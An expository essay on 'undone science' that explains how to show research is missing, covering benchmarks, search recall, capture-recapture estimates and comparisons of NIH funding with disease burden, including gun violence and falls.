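# Detecting Undone Science by Measuring What Research Portfolios Leave Out

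## What undone science is and what a claim of absence has to show

Undone science is research that funders, firms and researchers leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored although some group in society has identified it as worth doing. Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of the study of scientific ignorance, credits the idea to the sociologists David Hess, Scott Frickel and others, who have developed it since about 2007 at the intersection of science studies and research on social movements. Because missing research cannot be cited, a scholar who claims that it is missing must show its absence in some other way.

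Air pollution in Louisiana shows the difference between an unanswered question and an unstudied one. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) describe neighbourhoods beside refineries and chemical plants where, in the early 2000s, residents suspected that emissions were making them ill. To get a broad picture of the air, regulators sampled it for twenty-four hours every sixth day and compared the results with state limits, which Louisiana expresses as averages over eight hours or a year. The unanswered question was whether those average levels harmed the people nearby. Officials were collecting data that bore on it, and residents disputed the reassuring conclusions. The unstudied question, or nearly so, was how health is affected by a few minutes of very high concentration when a plant burns off gas or has an accident. Averages hide such peaks, and even the monitoring programme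 that Shell Chemical began in the town of Norco in 2002 was meant to measure long-term averages. More data of the same kind might therefore settle whether average levels were harmful, but not what the peaks do to health.

### The concept and the evidence behind it

A gap in research counts as undone science only if somebody wants it filled. Most unstudied questions don't qualify, because nobody has a reason to want them answered. In the original definition, the research is wanted by social movements and civil society organisations that see a broad social benefit in it, though patients or practitioners can fill the same role.

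Hess attributes such gaps to funding, an explanation Frickel and colleagues adopt. Research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so the knowledge that gets made tends to rest on the interests of privileged groups. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree, scientists keep some autonomy, and some projects need no outside grant. Research can also become "incomplete", as the definition puts it, when scientists abandon it partway. Wehling reports an ethnography by June Jeon of scientists who dropped their topics when the funding ended and justified the move to themselves as what a mature scientist does.

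The evidence in the 2010 article comes from four qualitative studies. Gwen Ottinger worked as a technical volunteer for two environmental groups and interviewed more than fifty people about air monitoring. Jeff Howard interviewed twenty-seven regulators, campaigners, chemists and others about a proposal to phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. Sahra Gibbon did fieldwork at a British breast cancer charity, with more than forty-five interviews and five focus groups. Joanna Kempner interviewed academics about research they avoid as too contentious. Three of the four studies concern health and the environment. By its own account, the article is meant to map the idea and cannot settle how far it generalises. The cases show that undone science occurs and how it comes about, but they give no estimate of its extent.

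The chlorine dispute is the most instructive of the four for measuring gaps, because it contains two absences with different causes. North American regulators restricted a chemical only when a detailed risk calculation for that particular substance supported doing so. Campaigners replied that nobody could ever test all the chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products this way, since there are tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Frickel and colleagues call such research "undoable science". The campaigners also wanted systematic work on alternatives to chlorine, which was technically feasible but lacked money and trained chemists after a century in which industry had focused its research on chlorine. A count of publications would show both gaps, but more funding would close only the second.

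Ottinger's case shows how an official standard can keep a question off the agenda. Residents collected air in cheap samplers called buckets, which fill within minutes and can therefore catch short peaks in pollution. Laboratories analyzed the samples with the same method that regulators use, which gave the results some credibility with experts. But when activists announced that a 2001 sample near a refinery contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit, experts rejected the comparison. A state official, complaining about similar headlines, said that such data do not apply to an ambient air standard. He was right in that a reading over minutes cannot show that an eight-hour or annual average is too high, but the standard did not cover the short peaks that the residents were asking about.

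### Who decides that a gap is worth filling

Sociologists have many words for what people do not know. Gross (2007) complains in *The unknown in process* that they use these words inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. Frickel and colleagues borrow three of his terms. Nonknowledge is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. Negative knowledge is knowledge that people judge dangerous or not worth pursuing. Nescience is a lack of knowledge that nobody is aware of until a surprise reveals it.

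The same gap can be nonknowledge to one group and negative knowledge to another. In Gibbon's study, a marginal part of the breast cancer movement, with some allies among scientists, saw environmental causes of the disease as obviously important and neglected. The dominant research networks and most advocates prioritized genetics and lifestyle, and on the authors' reading they treated environmental causes as not worth pursuing. Many of the women Gibbon interviewed thought it improper for lay people to tell scientists what to study. The two groups could have agreed on how many papers existed and still disagreed about whether anything was missing.

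Some people also want less research. Animal rights groups want certain experiments to stop, and nearly everybody accepts that the Nuremberg Code should prevent some experiments on human beings. So the absence of research doesn't by itself show whether the research should be done. Anyone who calls for it has to say who wants it and why, and has to address the considered reasons other people have for not doing it.

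Nescience limits what any method can detect. Wehling gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that chemists first made at the end of the 1920s and praised for their stability. Some risk assessment preceded mass production in the 1930s, but no one considered that the gases might rise to the stratosphere, break up and destroy ozone. An auditor of research portfolios in 1935 would have found no gap, because no one had yet thought of the question. Wehling notes that undone science usually concerns known unknowns, or at least unknowns that somebody could come to know.

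Croissant (2014) points out in *Agnotology* that not every problem of ignorance is a problem of absent knowledge. The best-known case is the tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on existing studies that linked smoking to lung cancer.

### Studying what is not there

In *Absences*, published in *Social Epistemology*, Frickel (2014) asks, "How does one study what is not there?" He argues that scholars had theorised the forms and social causes of absence at length but had paid too little attention to method. He offers ten methodological considerations as a provisional basis for empirical work, with a short illustration from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. His earlier work there examined the gaps in knowledge that the US Environmental Protection Agency's testing programme left after the storm.

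Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, replied to the article and took up several of the ten. Frickel wants researchers to measure relations of absence, meaning which actors and connections are missing from a setting. He also wants them to make causal arguments about the conditions and mechanisms that produce absences, to compare several cases to find patterns, and to watch for new absences that their own work creates.

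For measurement, Gaudet mainly suggests social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom. She describes a map of one scientist's contacts, made for the leader of a basic research laboratory. No commercial or economic actors appeared on it, and interviews with people in the laboratory corroborated their absence. The example is small, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to research portfolios. Gaudet used theory to decide which kinds of actor to look for, the map showed none, and a separate source of evidence confirmed the result.

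She also distinguishes active non-knowledge, which is ignorance that scientists take into account when they plan their work, from latent non-knowledge, which they leave out of account. People outside science may be familiar with latent non-knowledge. *Using Institutional Ethnography to Examine the Social Organization of Absence* (McCauley, 2014) describes examples among volunteers who test rivers and creeks around Cincinnati. A kayaker wanted to know whether the water was safe for recreation, a fisherman whether he could eat his catch, and a farmer whether his fertiliser was reaching the stream. Each had a precise question about a particular waterway, and none could find an answer. People like these are often the best source of questions to check a portfolio against.

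Rappert (2015), in *Sensing Absence*, doubts that any single technique is enough to find what is missing, because every method directs attention to some things and so leaves out others. He is right, and this is an objection to any claim to have found all the gaps in a field, but it is a much weaker objection to a claim about one gap. Rappert allows that an absence can be identified for a specific purpose, and a claim with a stated question, search and standard of comparison is limited in this way.

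### Four conditions for a claim of absence

A claim that research on some question is missing has to meet four conditions:

1. The question is stated precisely.
2. A search would have found the work if it existed.
3. A defensible benchmark predicts more research than the search found.
4. Innocent explanations for the shortfall have undergone a test.

A claim of absence must first state its question precisely, because the wording determines how many studies count. The health effects of air pollution have a vast literature, but the effects of ten-minute benzene peaks on people who live beside refineries may have almost none. Anyone can make a subject look neglected by narrowing the wording far enough, so the question should be one that somebody outside the study wants answered, and it should be fixed before the search begins. Finding that wording takes expertise. The sociologist Robert Merton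 called the result "specified ignorance", the explicit recognition of something not yet known that needs to be known. Wehling points out that scientists therefore overlook whatever they do not specify because it looks unimportant or unlikely to win funding.

The condition about searching is needed because a poor search can make a field look empty. *Ancient Plates and Pirate Anchors*, an essay on the blog Extinct, recalls the coelacanth, a fish that scientists knew only from fossils and thought long extinct until a living one turned up in 1938. A search can miss research because governments classify it or companies keep it as a trade secret. McCauley found that certification rules can also keep data out of view. Ohio's environmental agency accepts water data for regulatory use only from collectors with its highest level of certification. Two of the volunteer groups she studied held the level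 below, where the annual paperwork alone took an estimated eighty hours of staff time, and both had decided against going higher. Other groups had no certificate at all, though scientists oversaw their testing. Somebody who searched only the state's regulatory data would conclude that no one had tested those creeks. Searching only the most convenient database repeats the mistake of the man in an old joke, retold by Rappert, who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

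Even a perfect search yields only a number, and a number is not yet an absence. Rappert's example is the evening news: to say that a topic is missing from it is to judge how much coverage the topic should have had. A benchmark makes that judgement explicit. It is an outside measure, such as the illness a disease causes or the number of patients who ask about it, from which one can derive an expected amount of research. The comparison then takes the form of an observed-to-expected ratio:

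ratio = O / E, with E = b × N

Here O is the amount of research found on the question, N is the size of the portfolio, and b is the share of the portfolio that the benchmark assigns to the question. A ratio of 1 means the question gets what the benchmark predicts, and a ratio of 0.25 means it gets a quarter of that. The same formula works for projects, papers or money.

Suppose a funder supports 2,000 projects and a disease accounts for 3% of the illness in the population. If the benchmark is share of illness, we would expect 60 projects on the disease. A search finds 12, a ratio of 0.2. If a check then shows that the search catches only 60% of the relevant projects, the true number is about 20 and the ratio rises to 0.33. But if the benchmark is instead the share of patients' own questions that concern the disease, and that share is 1%, the expected number falls to 20 and the ratio becomes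 1. The gap disappears even though the projects are the same. A ratio therefore means little unless its benchmark is named, and the choice of benchmark needs a defence that does not depend on the result it gives.

If every project belongs to exactly one question, the expected numbers add up to the whole portfolio, so when one question gets more projects than expected, another must get fewer. Almost any portfolio will therefore have some ratios of actual to expected projects below 1, and if the budget is fixed, objecting to one of them also means proposing to take resources from somewhere else. Finding no projects on a question is surprising only if the benchmark predicts a fair number of them. If projects fell on questions independently and at the predicted rate, the chance of finding none would be e^(−E), where E is the expected number. That is 37% when the benchmark predicts one project,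 5% when it predicts three, and less than one in 20,000 when it predicts ten.

A low ratio does not show why research is missing, even when the benchmark is sound. The research may be infeasible, as testing chlorinated chemicals one by one was. Another funder may already pay for it, or nobody may have applied. Researchers may also have dropped the idea privately, as some of Kempner's interviewees did for fear of activists, in which case the funder would have no record of a refusal. The cause matters because some of these explanations are more innocent than others, and they call for different remedies.

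## Counting the research that exists

The amount of research on a question, O in the observed-to-expected ratio, is harder to count than it looks. Two official counts of the same funder's work can differ by a quarter. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had reported that about 10% of its budget goes to women's health. Congress asked for an independent count, and the National Academies' *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025) put the share at 7.9% of grant money in fiscal year 2023. The report attributes the difference mainly to better tools for recognising relevant grants and to the removal of double counting. But NIH had never published its full definition of women's health, so part of the difference may come from the two counts using different definitions.

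### What belongs in the count, and in what unit

*Committee Analysis of National Institutes of Health Grant Funding* (Al-Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the appendix on method, explains which grants the committee counted as research on women's health. The committee excluded pregnancy grants that measured only the baby's health and kept those that also planned to look at the mother. It included grants on diseases that both sexes get if the disease mainly affects women or the grant focused on sex differences. The appendix also gives the period (fiscal years 2013 to 2023), the boundary (every grant in NIH's public database) and the date the data were obtained, which matters because NIH updates the database weekly. The audit covers only NIH grants, so it can't show that a question is unfunded everywhere. A charity or another government may pay for research that NIH doesn't.

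The unit of counting can change the result as much as the definition does. Between 2013 and 2023, the share of NIH grant money that went to women's health fell from 9.7% to 7.9%, but the share of grants fell only from 9.3% to 8.7%. The share of money fell further because the average women's health grant went from slightly larger than the NIH average to about 10% smaller, a change that a count of grants misses. In dollars, not adjusted for inflation, the funding rose from $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion. The audit's total of 811,599 grants is the sum of eleven annual counts, so a project funded in five of those years is counted five times.

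Funding totals can also mislead, because some kinds of research cost more than others. One expensive trial can make a question look well funded, and a field that needs only interviews can look neglected even when it has all the money it can use. Papers appear years after the work begins, and counting them leaves out research that was abandoned or never published. Counting trials suits questions about treatments but misses the laboratory work behind them. Counting researchers can show that forty papers on a question all come from the same two people. Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) found some evidence that NIH's funding for clinical trials follows deaths and hospital admissions more closely than its other funding does, so an audit that counted only trials might find smaller gaps than an audit of basic research.

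### What the databases leave out

NIH lists the projects it funds in a public database called RePORTER, with each project's title, abstract, cost and a short statement of its relevance to public health. The database doesn't include full proposals or the applications that NIH turned down. A separate system called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization (RCDC) sorts the projects into categories at the end of each fiscal year. Each category has a "fingerprint", a list of weighted terms that NIH experts choose. Software compares the fingerprint with the text of a project and assigns the project to the category if the overlap passes a threshold.

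The June 2026 edition of NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) listed 332 categories. The categories overlap, and in nearly all of them NIH counts the full cost of every project. In its guide to the system, NIH gives the example of an imaginary project on depression in older men with diabetes, which would count in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. Some projects fall into no category.

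Overlap of this kind can inflate the ratio. Suppose the average project is counted in three categories, while the benchmark's shares add up to 100%. The observed totals then add up to three times the portfolio, and the average ratio, weighted by the expected numbers, is 3 instead of 1. A topic with half the research it should have could show a ratio of 1.5 and appear well funded.

The categories also change over time. NIH created one for polycystic ovary syndrome only in 2022 and does not apply new categories to past years, so its table is blank for earlier years even though such research existed. For fiscal year 2024, it moved Women's Health from manual to automated coding. NIH (2025) explained that this changed the reported figures but not the actual funding, so the old and new figures are not comparable. It removed the old series from its public table.

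To look beyond one funder, auditors mostly use publication databases. OpenAlex is free and open, Dimensions is a commercial database that links papers to grants and patents, and Web of Science is an older commercial index. A search of abstracts finds only papers whose abstracts are in the database. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5% of the works in OpenAlex's May 2024 version had no English abstract, partly because abstracts from Elsevier and Springer Nature journals were missing and partly because OpenAlex counts items such as tables of contents as works. But *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) found that OpenAlex had abstracts for 99.4% of a sample of 4,000 biomedical papers, so coverage evidently depends heavily on the field and the kind of document. Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit metadata,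 had abstracts for 75% of the same sample and for none of the 360 Elsevier papers in it.

Research in languages other than English is easier to miss. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex's records of Chinese journal articles often lack page numbers and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that auditors use to match papers across databases. *Three Gaps in Computational Text Analysis Methods for Social Sciences* (Baden, Pipal and colleagues, 2022) reports that tools for analysing text are mostly built for English.

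Finding out who paid for a paper is harder still. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, compared database entries with the acknowledgements printed in samples of 100 to 250 papers. After they matched its funder names to organisations, Web of Science contained 73% of the funders, while OpenAlex contained 64% and Dimensions 60%. They matched nearly every name that appeared in at least 1,000 papers, but could not match 74% of the rarest names. Small charities and local groups are therefore the most likely to be missing, and they may be the ones paying for research that large funders neglect. Trends are also unreliable. The share of new Web of Science papers with any funding information rose from 5% in 2005 to more than half in 2021, so a count of funded papers would show growth on almost any topic.

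Auditors cannot find most company research. Surveys of business research report firms' total spending but, as Dalsgaard and colleagues point out, do not connect it with publications. Firms can also keep most of what they learn to themselves. Trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov help a little, because sponsors register many trials before they have results, so an auditor can find trials that never reached a journal. But registries don't cover laboratory work or internal product testing. Where firms do much of the work on a question, an audit of public records can establish at most that no research is publicly available.

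### Recognising the relevant records

Recall is the share of relevant records that a search finds, and precision is the share of the records it finds that are relevant. A claim that research is absent depends above all on recall. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a dataset for testing how well language models identify relevant records, suggests aiming for recall above 0.95 with precision around 0.5, because a researcher can easily discard an irrelevant paper but may never find a missed one.

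Keywords work well when researchers share a vocabulary. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three keyword filters on 1,456 randomised trials in the medical database MEDLINE, and the filters found between 91% and 98% of them. But MEDLINE held only those 1,456 of the 2,014 trials on the full list, so even the best filter found only 71% of the total. Women's health has no such standard vocabulary. The National Academies' committee first scored grants by more than 430 key terms, giving extra weight to terms in the title, but dropped the method because it misclassified too many grants in a pilot of 40. Keywords also fail when researchers remove sensitive words from their grant titles.

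Expert readers disagree. Two teams who coded 800 grants for the committee differed on about 8% of them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports a test on harder material, 1,131 titles and abstracts for a review of the social meaning of gaze. The review's leader and a team of four trained students screened them separately. Each found between 82% and 83% of the 316 studies that proved eligible on a full reading, but they agreed on only 73% of all the records.

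Language models have performed from very well to poorly in recent tests. The best result comes from *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which reports recall of 94% to 100% on five sets of records about sepsis. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports 77% to 100%, depending on the model and the review. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), an open model reached only 72% overall on seven pathogens. Seven runs of several models found 66% to 84% of the gaze studies. The models seem to do better on narrow clinical questions, though the pathogen result does not fit that pattern.

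Recall also depends on how the records are given to the model. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the gaze studies when it received the records in files of about 100, but 67% when it received them all at once. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the figures will soon be out of date, and an auditor has to measure recall on the question being audited.

The committee used GPT-4o for its final count, with an accuracy of about 97%. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only about 9% of grants were relevant, so a program that labeled every grant irrelevant would have been 91% accurate. Recall was 86%, up from 76% before the committee re-examined the grants on which the model and the human coders disagreed and corrected labels in the test set. Some of the human labels were probably wrong, but correcting them in light of the model's answers tends to make the model look better.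 *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* similarly refined its search terms on a list of 30 known articles, then used the same list to report that the search had found 97% of them. A fresh test set would avoid the problem in both cases.

For a broad topic, misses and false alarms can roughly cancel. The committee's classifier correctly rejected about 98.5% of irrelevant grants, and at these error rates its count of 8.7% of grants in 2023 would correspond to a true share of about 8.5%. For a rare question, false alarms can far outnumber the relevant grants. If 80 grants in a portfolio of 80,000 concerned some question, the same classifier would find 69 of them along with about 1,200 irrelevant grants. Anyone who counted the hits without reading them would think there was plenty of research on the question.

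### Putting a limit on a zero

Suppose a reader goes through 300 randomly chosen grants and finds none on the question. If a share p of the portfolio is relevant, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

This is the 95% upper limit, and dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. If readers recognise only 70% of relevant grants, the chance that they mark a random grant as relevant falls from p to 0.7p, and the limit rises to about 1.4%.

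In a portfolio of 80,000 grants, an upper limit of 1.4% allows for more than 1,100 grants on the question, so finding none in the sample does not come close to proving that none exist. Whether it suggests a gap depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is 5% of grants, the ratio of actual to expected grants is at most 0.28, which is strong evidence of a shortfall. If it is 1%, the question may have its full share. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 grants if readers recognise every relevant grant, and about 4,300 if they recognise 70%.

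The 70% recall is uncertain. If it comes from a test in which readers recognised 14 of 20 relevant grants, its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With recall at 46%, the upper limit on the share of relevant grants is 2.2%.

### Estimating what two searches missed

When searches do find something, the overlap between their results helps to estimate how much they missed. Ecologists count polar bears in the same way, using a method called capture–recapture or mark-and-recapture. They catch some bears, mark and release them, and see how many in a later catch carry marks. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) applies the method to deciding when a literature search can stop.

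Suppose one search finds 40 relevant studies, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The smaller search found 20 of the 40 studies in the larger one, or half. If it found half of all relevant studies, its 30 hits imply a total of 60:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of hits and m is the number in common. Together the searches found 50 different studies, so about 10 remain unseen. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's refined version of the formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. In this example it gives an estimated total of 59.5. When both searches find nothing, neither version can limit how much research might exist, because the simple formula is undefined and Chapman's gives a total of zero whatever the true number.

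The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a study found by one is no likelier than any other study to turn up in the other. The data from Figalová and colleagues allow a check, because the eligible studies are known. Applying the simple formula to pairs of their screenings gives the following, with the model in each case being GPT-5.4:

| Pair of screenings | Found by both | Found by only one | Estimated missed by both | Known to be missed by both |
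|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, run twice | 247 | 14 and 15 | 1 | 40 |
| Student team and model | 225 | 35 and 36 | 6 | 20 |
| Review leader and model | 216 | 46 and 45 | 10 | 9 |
| Review leader and student team | 212 | 50 and 48 | 11 | 6 |

Running the same model twice is a nearly useless check. Both runs miss mostly the same studies, so the overlap is large and the estimate is 1 missed study when at least 40 are missing. Pairs that include the review leader do much better. But the last column is a minimum, because the list of eligible studies includes only those that passed at least one of four screenings, one of which was the leader's. The leader also decided alone which studies were eligible.

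Most searches tend to find and miss the same studies, because a study with a clear English abstract in a well-indexed journal is easy for any search to find and an obscure report is hard. The estimated total is therefore usually too low and is best treated as a minimum. However, if one search covered mainly English sources and the other mainly Chinese ones, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high. Using different search methods helps. *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction* tested a keyword search and a citation search on 24 known articles. The keyword search found 12 and the citation search found 17, with 9 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 23. Of the four articles that both missed, two were in no bibliographic database, so more searching of the same kind would not have found them.

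### How finely to divide the portfolio

Even an accurate count can hide a gap if the category is too broad. NIH spent $33 billion on women's health research over the audit's eleven years. Breast cancer received more than $8 billion, while polycystic ovary syndrome, fibroids and several other conditions received $25 million a year or less, and the National Academies report that many conditions had little or no funding. The small sums may themselves be too high, because the committee could not split the cost of a grant that covered several conditions. A single condition can also be too broad a category. If it has 500 projects where the benchmark predicts 400, its ratio is 1.25, but a question within it that should have 10 projects may have none.

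Finer categories help up to a point. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) argues that labels such as "AI" and "quantum" are too coarse for decisions about research portfolios. It groups the papers in OpenAlex by shared references into about 100,000 research communities. The smallest has 25 papers, so a question with three papers has no community of its own, and a question with none does not appear at all.

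Dividing research into very fine categories also automatically produces empty ones. If a funder assigned each of 80,000 grants to one of 100,000 communities, at least 20,000 communities would have no grant, however sensibly the funder had chosen the grants. An auditor who decides on the question first avoids this problem.

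## Comparing research funding with disease burden

Disease burden is the usual benchmark for medical research because health agencies already publish figures on both illness and spending. An auditor matches a funder's categories to diseases, chooses a measure of burden, calculates the funding each disease would be expected to get for its burden, and compares this with what it gets. Most published comparisons concern NIH. Their results match for a few diseases and conflict for many, often because the auditors used different methods.

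### Matching diseases and measuring burden

The comparison can include only diseases with figures for both funding and burden. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues matched NIH's 285 categories to a database of disease burden in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (2021) and ended up with 46 diseases, which account for about two-thirds of the burden in the United States. Low back pain and headache are not among them. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) covers 59 disease areas, including both of these, but notes that food allergies are missing, although they reportedly affect more than 26 million Americans. A condition without its own category can't show up as neglected, however little research there is on it. NIH's categories also overlap, so the totals for related diseases include some of the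 same grants.

Most of the studies measure burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. For each disease, statisticians add the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with the disease, weighted by how disabling it is:

DALYs = years of life lost + disability weight × years lived with the disease

Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 25 years early accounts for 27 DALYs.

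The choice of measure matters most for diseases that disable many people but kill few. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) uses North American figures for 29 conditions. Depression ranks first among them by DALYs but ties for 24th by deaths. Dental disorders rank first by new cases but cause no recorded deaths.

Gillum and colleagues found that DALYs predicted NIH's spending better than any other measure. DALYs explained 33% of the variation, compared with 12% for years of life lost, 8% for deaths and almost none for new cases. Ballreich and colleagues give an earlier result of this kind as one reason for using DALYs, but it is a weak reason, because choosing the measure that best fits the spending makes the funder look as well aligned with disease burden as possible. Their other reason, that DALYs count both death and disability, is better.

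### From burden to expected funding

The simplest rule is proportional: every disease should get the same amount of money per DALY.

A regression derives the rule from the funder's own spending instead. In linear form, with F for a disease's funding and D for its DALYs,

F = a + bD + r

The auditor finds the a and b that make the squares of the residuals, r, add up to as little as possible. The expected amount for a disease is a + bD, and its residual is the number of dollars it gets above or below that. In logarithmic form,

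ln F = a + b ln D + r

Here the expected amount is proportional to D^b, and the residual is the natural log of the ratio of actual to expected funding, so a residual of −0.69 means that the disease gets half the expected amount. The exponent b is called an elasticity. Expected funding is proportional to burden if b is 1, but if b is 0.5, a disease with four times the burden is expected to get only twice the money. Estimates for NIH are close to 0.5.

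Researchers usually prefer the logarithmic form because funding varies so widely between diseases. In 2006, NIH spent $17 million on otitis media (ear infections) and $2.9 billion on AIDS. The few largest amounts dominate a linear regression, whereas on a logarithmic scale a doubling counts the same at any size.

The choice of rule can change whether a disease appears overfunded or underfunded. The table below shows actual funding divided by expected funding under each of the three rules, using data from Gillum and colleagues. The logarithmic column uses their published residuals, and the other two are calculated from their funding and DALY figures. COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes.

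| Condition | DALYs (thousands) | NIH funding, 2006 ($ million) | Proportional rule | Logarithmic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4,564 | 335 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| COPD | 1,647 | 67 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| AIDS | 583 | 2,902 | 11.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Cervical cancer | 125 | 97 | 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 118 | 110 | 2.1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Peptic ulcer | 40 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
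| Tuberculosis | 10 | 150 | 35 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

COPD receives less than expected under every rule, and AIDS receives far more. But cervical cancer receives nearly twice its proportional share but less than half of what the logarithmic regression predicts, a reversal that Gillum and colleagues point out. Both regressions predict high funding even for diseases with little burden. The linear one starts at $379 million for a disease with no burden and adds only $33 for each DALY.

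The form of the regression also changes how well burden seems to explain funding. For these 29 conditions, the logarithmic regression explains 33% of the variation in funding, while the linear one explains less than 1%.

Another weakness of a regression as a benchmark is that its expected amounts describe how the funder usually treats a disease of a given burden. If NIH habitually gives too little to common diseases, the expected amounts for those diseases will also be too low, which is why depression looks less neglected in the regression columns than in the proportional one. An auditor can use a regression to find exceptions to a funder's pattern, but not to show that the pattern is wrong. The expected amounts in a logarithmic regression also don't have to add up to the budget. In Gillum and colleagues' regression they total $12.7 billion, although NIH spent $11.9 billion on the 29 conditions,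 and 18 of the 29 come out as underfunded.

### Gun violence and falls

Gun violence research has one of the largest shortfalls measured this way. In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, Stark and Shah (2017) matched the 30 leading specific causes of death in the United States by hand to MEDLINE subject headings. For each cause, they counted the papers published from 2004 to 2015 and added up the funding that federal agencies, including NIH, awarded over the same years. They then ran separate logarithmic regressions of funding and paper counts on the death rate.

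Stark and Shah's regressions predicted $1.4 billion in research funding and 38,897 papers for a cause with gun violence's death rate. Gun violence research received $22 million (1.6% of the prediction) and produced 1,738 papers (4.5%). Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, killed about as many people as gun violence, but gun violence research had about 0.7% of the funding and 4% of the papers that sepsis research had.

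The finding is stronger because gun research is short of both funding and papers. Low federal funding alone could mean that the research is cheap to do, or that charities or universities pay for it instead. In either case, the number of papers in MEDLINE could still be normal.

To compare causes of death, Stark and Shah divided each residual by its estimated standard error, which gives a "studentized" residual. Among 30 causes, one or two should lie more than two standard errors from the regression line by chance. Gun violence had the lowest studentized residual for papers and the second-lowest for funding, after falls.

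The result for falls shows why a residual alone isn't enough to infer a cause. WRVO's *Gun Violence Should Be Treated As A Public Health Crisis, Study Says*, a public radio report on the findings, attributed the lack of funding to a 1996 restriction on federal gun research. That law may well have mattered, but it can't explain why falls were even more underfunded. Stark and Shah note that research on injuries of all kinds has long had little support, which may account for part of the shortfall for guns. Comparing gun violence with other injuries is therefore fairer, and it still had less funding and fewer papers than motor vehicle accidents or poisonings.

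Some of the gap for falls may also come from the method, because a search for falls could miss projects that would prevent them but are described as work on ageing or brittle bones. Deaths are also a crude measure of burden. Stark and Shah expect counting years of life lost or lived with disability to widen the gap for gun violence, which disproportionately affects the young and injures many more people than it kills. Counting years of life lost would probably narrow the gap for falls, which mostly kill older people.

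### NIH spending since 1996

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999), in *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease*, compared NIH's spending on 29 conditions in 1996 with their burden in 1994. DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding. Incidence and prevalence had no relation to funding, and deaths and years of life lost had a weak one. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were relatively well funded on every measure used to predict funding, while COPD, perinatal conditions (those around birth) and peptic ulcer were relatively underfunded. Whether some other diseases were well funded or underfunded depended on the measure.

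In 1998 the Institute of Medicine, at the request of Congress, recommended that NIH give more weight to burden. Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison, using burden in 2004 and funding in 2006, to see whether NIH had done so. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding. They correctly conclude that alignment had not improved, but the figures don't show that it got worse, because with only 29 conditions a rough 95% interval around the 33% runs from about 9% to 62%.

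AIDS received $2,474 million more than expected from the logarithmic regression, diabetes $390 million more and perinatal conditions $297 million more. Depression received $719 million less, injuries $691 million less and COPD $613 million less. Perinatal conditions had been among the most underfunded ten years earlier. Their funding had only kept pace with NIH's budget since then, but their estimated DALYs had fallen by 55%, so the change came almost entirely from a drop in their expected funding.

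Gillum and colleagues also tried adding measures of public interest. With charity revenue in the regression, they explained 41% of the variation, and alcohol abuse moved from $202 million below its expected amount to $152 million above it. Including charity revenue helps explain NIH's funding but makes the regression a poor benchmark, because charities lobby for their diseases. If lobbying is one reason why some diseases get too little, the regression will build that shortfall into the expected amounts.

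Ballreich and colleagues asked whether funding follows changes in burden. In 2019, DALYs alone explained 29% of the variation in NIH funding across the 46 diseases they studied, with an elasticity of 0.55. Funding in 2008 explained 88%. When they included both years' DALYs, health care spending and 2008 funding in one regression, only 2008 funding was statistically significant. They conclude that NIH mostly repeats its earlier allocations.

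Across the 46 diseases, the correlation between the change in burden and the change in funding was only 0.08. Drug use disorders rose from 3.5% to 5.5% of all DALYs, an increase of 58%, and their funding rose by 25% after inflation. The share due to HIV/AIDS fell by 40%, and its funding fell by 19%. In both cases NIH funding changed in the same direction as the burden, but by a smaller percentage. Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled, from $530 million to $2.4 billion, while their share of the burden rose by only 4%.

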